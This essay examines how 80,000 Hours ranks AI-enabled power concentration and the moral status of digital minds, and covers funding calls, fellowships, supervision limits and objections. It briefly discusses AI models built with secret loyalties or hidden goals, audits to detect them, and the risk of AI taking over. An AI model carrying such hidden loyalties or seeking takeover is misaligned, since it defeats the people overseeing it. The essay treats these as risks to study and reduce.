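80,000 Hours ranks power concentration second, with its highest level of recommendation, but advises most readers to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly. For someone well placed to help, 80,000 Hours says working on it is "pretty likely to be your best option".

There are good reasons for this unusual advice. Few jobs exist, and Hadshar isn't confident enough in any intervention to send many people towards it. Badly executed work could also make things worse. A detailed account of how to stage a coup with AI might give someone the idea, and if everyone came to believe their rivals were planning one, some might try to act first. Other work might only change who ends up with power. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave the example of auditing AI models for secret loyalties. Audits could stop a company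 from staging a coup, but they could also stop a well-intentioned company from building in a way to disable its systems if a government misused them.

Suppose a careful newcomer adds 20 units of good, while a careless one adds 10 but has a 4% chance of doing 500 units of harm, for an average of −10. An appeal that brings in only ten careful people adds 200 units. A public appeal that brings in the same ten and thirty careless people does 100 units of net harm on average. A public appeal can therefore do harm even when the problem deserves its high rank because of what the right person could add, since the result depends on everyone who responds.

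80,000 Hours can't control who reads the page. Hadshar suggests that people who lack good judgement on the subject, and have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback, should probably work on something else. This advice is sensible, but people with poor judgement often don't realise they have it. A funder or adviser who has seen someone's work is better placed to decide.

Keeping the risk in mind can still be useful. If Ruth took a security job at an AI company, she could make it harder for anyone to insert a secret loyalty into the company's models, without calling herself a specialist in power concentration. But 80,000 Hours would probably not count her as working on the problem, so the problem would look as neglected as before even if thousands of readers followed its main advice.

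Commenting on Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, a funder at Coefficient Giving hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on the risk by 2027, and invited people with plans to apply for money to change careers. The funder also expected "rough going for the first 50 people", because much of the problem still needed defining. Tenfold growth from a few dozen people would mean several hundred, most of whom would have to learn from pioneers who were still working out what to do.

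### Digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems that share at least some important features with animal minds. A being has moral status if it matters in its own right, for instance because it can suffer. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* warns of two opposite mistakes. People could create huge numbers of suffering AI systems and take no notice, or they could give freedom and resources to systems that feel nothing, and lose control of dangerous AI as a result. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 82% thought or leaned towards thinking that no AI system of the time was conscious. But nearly 40% were inclined to think some future systems would be, while about 27% were inclined to think they wouldn't. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and a chatbot's claims about its own feelings may only reflect the human writing it learned from.

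80,000 Hours published its profile on the moral status of digital minds in September 2024. Fenwick (2024) introduced it in a post, *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?*, which explained that the staff did not rank the issue among their top problems because it was an emerging challenge "without a full field devoted to it". In the profile, Fenwick estimated that perhaps only a few dozen people were working on the most useful questions, and knew of little dedicated funding. 80,000 Hours labels the work "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than on its top problems.

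The profile is for a fairly wide range of people. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists are obvious candidates, but Fenwick thinks much of the most important work is technical and needs experience in machine learning. Established academics could start spending some of their time on the subject right away, while people early in their careers might first need several years of reading, courses and research assistance. Fenwick also suggests donating, because a new field that is partly about nonhuman interests has few large funders. He is wary of people becoming public advocates for AI systems before researchers understand them better.

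Fenwick adds that, because the field is so undeveloped, some readers may do best to start in AI safety or governance and use that experience to move across later. This is reasonable advice for an individual, but the listing may not relieve crowding in AI safety for some years, because these readers will compete for the same junior posts as everyone else until they move.

Digital minds remained an emerging challenge in the June 2025 revision. By January 2026, the emerging challenges ranked fourth as a group in Small Wars Journal's copy of the list. At least part of this rise came from the new layout, but a reader who saw only the list could easily conclude that digital minds had overtaken climate change because of new evidence.

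### Objections to the framing

Hadshar's profile on power concentration lists possible ways to reduce the risk. A commenter on the EA Forum complained that it left out the best one, a ban on superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. The reply was that power could become dangerously concentrated without superintelligence, so a ban might have to cover AGI too and begin quite soon. The omission matters because newcomers will probably choose from the ideas in the profile.

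Another commenter doubted that concentrated power would be so bad. The commenter argued that most people's selfish wants are small compared with a galaxy's resources, so rulers with that much would mostly act on their altruism. Hadshar's profile contains a partial answer, which is that people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits.

Another objection is that work to prevent power concentration, the second problem on the list, could worsen the first, losing control of AI. A single AI developer with no competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, so concentrated power might reduce the risk of losing control. If there were a 20% chance that AI would take over and destroy everything of value in the future, a human takeover that prevented this would be the lesser evil only if it destroyed less than 20% of that value. Hadshar replies that the struggle for control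 could make people take bigger risks with AI, and thinks it is unclear whether power concentration would increase or reduce other AI risks overall. Some work, such as auditing models for hidden goals, should help with both problems.

People also disagree about what the problem includes. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand control to AI, told Hadshar that separating human rulers from AI ones was arbitrary. Hadshar largely agreed in the March interview and said the division was for simplicity. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* also says that there are many kinds and degrees of concentrated power, not all of which are extreme risks. Two people who join this field in the same month could therefore end up working on quite different things.

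The main objection to working on digital minds is that philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries without reaching agreement, so a few more people may not help. Fenwick answers that much of the technical and policy work doesn't depend on settling the question. One example is a proposal to test whether an AI system can report accurately on its own internal states. This answer works well for research of that kind, but less well for the basic question of whether a computer can feel anything.

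Critics might also say that the field won't stay neglected, because interest will grow as AI systems become more common and begin to speak up for themselves. Fenwick points to factory farming, where concern did not keep pace with the enormous growth in the number of animals. An AI company could also train its systems to deny having feelings. People who start now will have a lasting effect if Fenwick is right, but will mostly gain a few years' head start if the critics are.

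### Grants, fellowships and vacancies by late 2026

Readers of the power concentration profile could express interest through a form run by Forethought, which had published the coups paper. The form, *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, offered funding, introductions to experts and help setting up projects. People could apply without relevant expertise or a definite idea, though they might not get a reply. The form closed on 1 February 2026.

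The next opportunity, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, was much larger. It invited applications until 2 July 2026 from applicants including research groups, new organisations and individuals. Longview expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. A single grant at the top of that range would be worth $3 million, three-quarters of the maximum the 2024 programme could have given to all its projects combined. Individuals could apply for money to change careers, usually for about three months. Longview hoped to hear from economists, lawyers, civil servants, former military officers and journalists as well as AI researchers.

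Longview and 80,000 Hours appear to disagree about how fast the field should grow. Longview says too few people work on the problem directly, and its programme officer asked readers of *New RFP on extreme power concentration* to send the call to anyone who should be doing so. But Longview also required applicants to explain how their work might backfire, and a public ranking can't screen people that way.

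The field of digital minds already had its own training route. In 2025, the funders Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund set up the Digital Sentience Consortium. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, the consortium issued the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness and moral status. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* lists research fellowships, support for people moving into the field, and funding for new organisations.

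More places to work on digital minds followed in 2026. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, a review of the field's news, reported that MATS, SPAR and the Future Impact Group were all running fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience. *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship* advertised a week in Cambridge in August for 15 people, each with a mentor. Longview Philanthropy held another funding round in July, announced in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026). Its *Request for Proposals* says its career fellowships last from a few months to a year.

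Permanent jobs are harder to find. Eleos AI, which specialises in digital minds, had only two openings in the June 2026 hiring snapshot and doesn't appear when readers browse 80,000 Hours' job board by organisation. For power concentration, Hadshar names several interested organisations, including Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Both do a lot of other work, so their vacancies are a poor guide to how many jobs there are on this problem.

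Applicant numbers would show whether either field was becoming crowded, but Longview Philanthropy gives none for its power concentration call. It extended the deadline for the digital minds round by two weeks, perhaps because it wanted more applications or because people had asked for more time. Its *Digital Sentience Fund* describes talent as the field's "top bottleneck". The trouble over "talent gaps" is a reason not to read that phrase as meaning that most applicants will succeed.

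It is also uncertain how much either field has grown. 80,000 Hours' new career guide says a handful of people work on digital minds, while the 2024 profile said a few dozen. The number is unlikely to have fallen with so many new fellowships, so the guide probably uses a narrower definition.

### Listings, papers and funders

The order of events makes it difficult to credit 80,000 Hours with much of this growth.

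| Date | Power concentration | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute reviews grant applications | Profile appears in September; Eleos AI launches in October |
| 2025 | Coups paper and short profile in April; near the top of the list in June; longer profile in December | First large funding call; listed among the emerging challenges |
| Early 2026 | Forethought's form closes | New fellowships and two new organisations |
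| July 2026 | Longview's call closes | Longview's new round closes |

The Future of Life Institute was funding work on power concentration before 80,000 Hours listed AI-enabled power grabs. The first profile came out in the same month as the paper it drew on, so either could have persuaded someone who became interested that spring. Longview's stated reasons are about AI itself, particularly the possibility that someone could take steps towards lasting control within five years.

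Digital minds had plenty of publicity too. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and newspapers around the world covered the story. In one 2023 survey, about 18% of Americans believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Anthropic had hired a researcher to work on AI welfare by the time 80,000 Hours published its profile, which recommends getting in touch with him.

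Digital minds ranked below power concentration on the list and had a weaker recommendation, yet by mid-2026, a year after the June 2025 revision, it had more dedicated fellowships. This suggests that funders and training programmes affected a problem's growth more than its rank did. The evidence is weak, because there are only two cases and researchers had been studying consciousness for decades before anyone wrote about AI-enabled coups. The advice to keep power concentration in mind may also have held people back, as intended.

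The listings could have influenced the funders, but influence probably ran in several directions. Hadshar thanked several people for comments and discussion, including Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, who was lead author on the coups paper, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor. When people in the same circle write the papers, advise on the ranking and give out grants, all three may follow from the same conversations.

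Longview may already have evidence. Its applicants for career funding had to write up to 200 words about why they wanted to work on power concentration, so it could count how many mentioned 80,000 Hours, the coups paper or the news. It could also ask what they would otherwise have done, to distinguish people spreading out within the field, who would have joined an alignment team, for example, from newcomers who make the field larger, such as those who would have stayed at a law firm.

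### Joining a field early

Fenwick compares digital minds to AI safety in 2014, when only a few people worked on catastrophic risks from AI and it wasn't clear which research would succeed. Some of those people now lead the field. Early members can set up organisations, choose the first questions and train the next group, which is difficult once a subject is urgent. Each newcomer to a very small field may also add more than the one before, as at the start of Kitcher's S-shaped curve.

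Early entrants may also find that a problem is less important than it seemed, as 80,000 Hours said could happen with power grabs. That would be useful to learn, as long as the people who had built careers on the problem were willing to say so and leave.

AI safety is a flattering comparison, however, because we already know it grew. Fenwick's other example, that 80,000 Hours was discussing pandemics years before COVID-19, is flattering in the same way. A fairer test would count every niche problem the staff promoted early, including those that never grew.

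Supervision is the most immediate limit. Suppose 40 people work on a problem and eight of them can each take on two newcomers a year. If 1% of the 9,444 people who applied to 80,000 Hours for advising in 2024 had chosen that problem, 94 people would have competed for 16 places, and some of the rest would have tried to work alone. Fenwick warns that it is easy to study digital minds badly, by "engaging in extensive and ungrounded speculation", and advises newcomers to work with the most careful researchers if they can. Most can't, because the field has only a few dozen people.

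Working alone is riskier where mistakes are hard to notice. An alignment researcher can check whether a new training method changes how a model behaves, but nobody can observe whether a policy has made a coup 10% less likely, or confirm that a particular system feels pain. Longview wants its grantees to produce something useful within months, but they may finish a report without reducing the risk at all. When people can't measure results, they tend to rely on what colleagues and funders admire, and a few early articles can influence which work is fashionable for years.

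For power concentration, many of those articles come from a small group. Hadshar helped write the paper behind the first profile and then wrote the second. Forethought published the paper, ran the form for newcomers and advises 80,000 Hours on its ranking. Hadshar called the second profile an interim overview, not a consensus view, and described several disagreements, including whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is the greater danger. These doubts appear in the full article and the post about it, but the list shows only that the problem ranks second.

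Whether the listings spread people out may depend mostly on who responds. An economist or former military officer who goes to work on power concentration would probably never have applied to an alignment team, and may need little supervision even at first. A recent computer science graduate needs much more supervision, and may take a place that another graduate would have filled. 80,000 Hours could keep both problems where they are on the list and say on each profile which kinds of people the field can use this year, starting with those who could soon supervise others.
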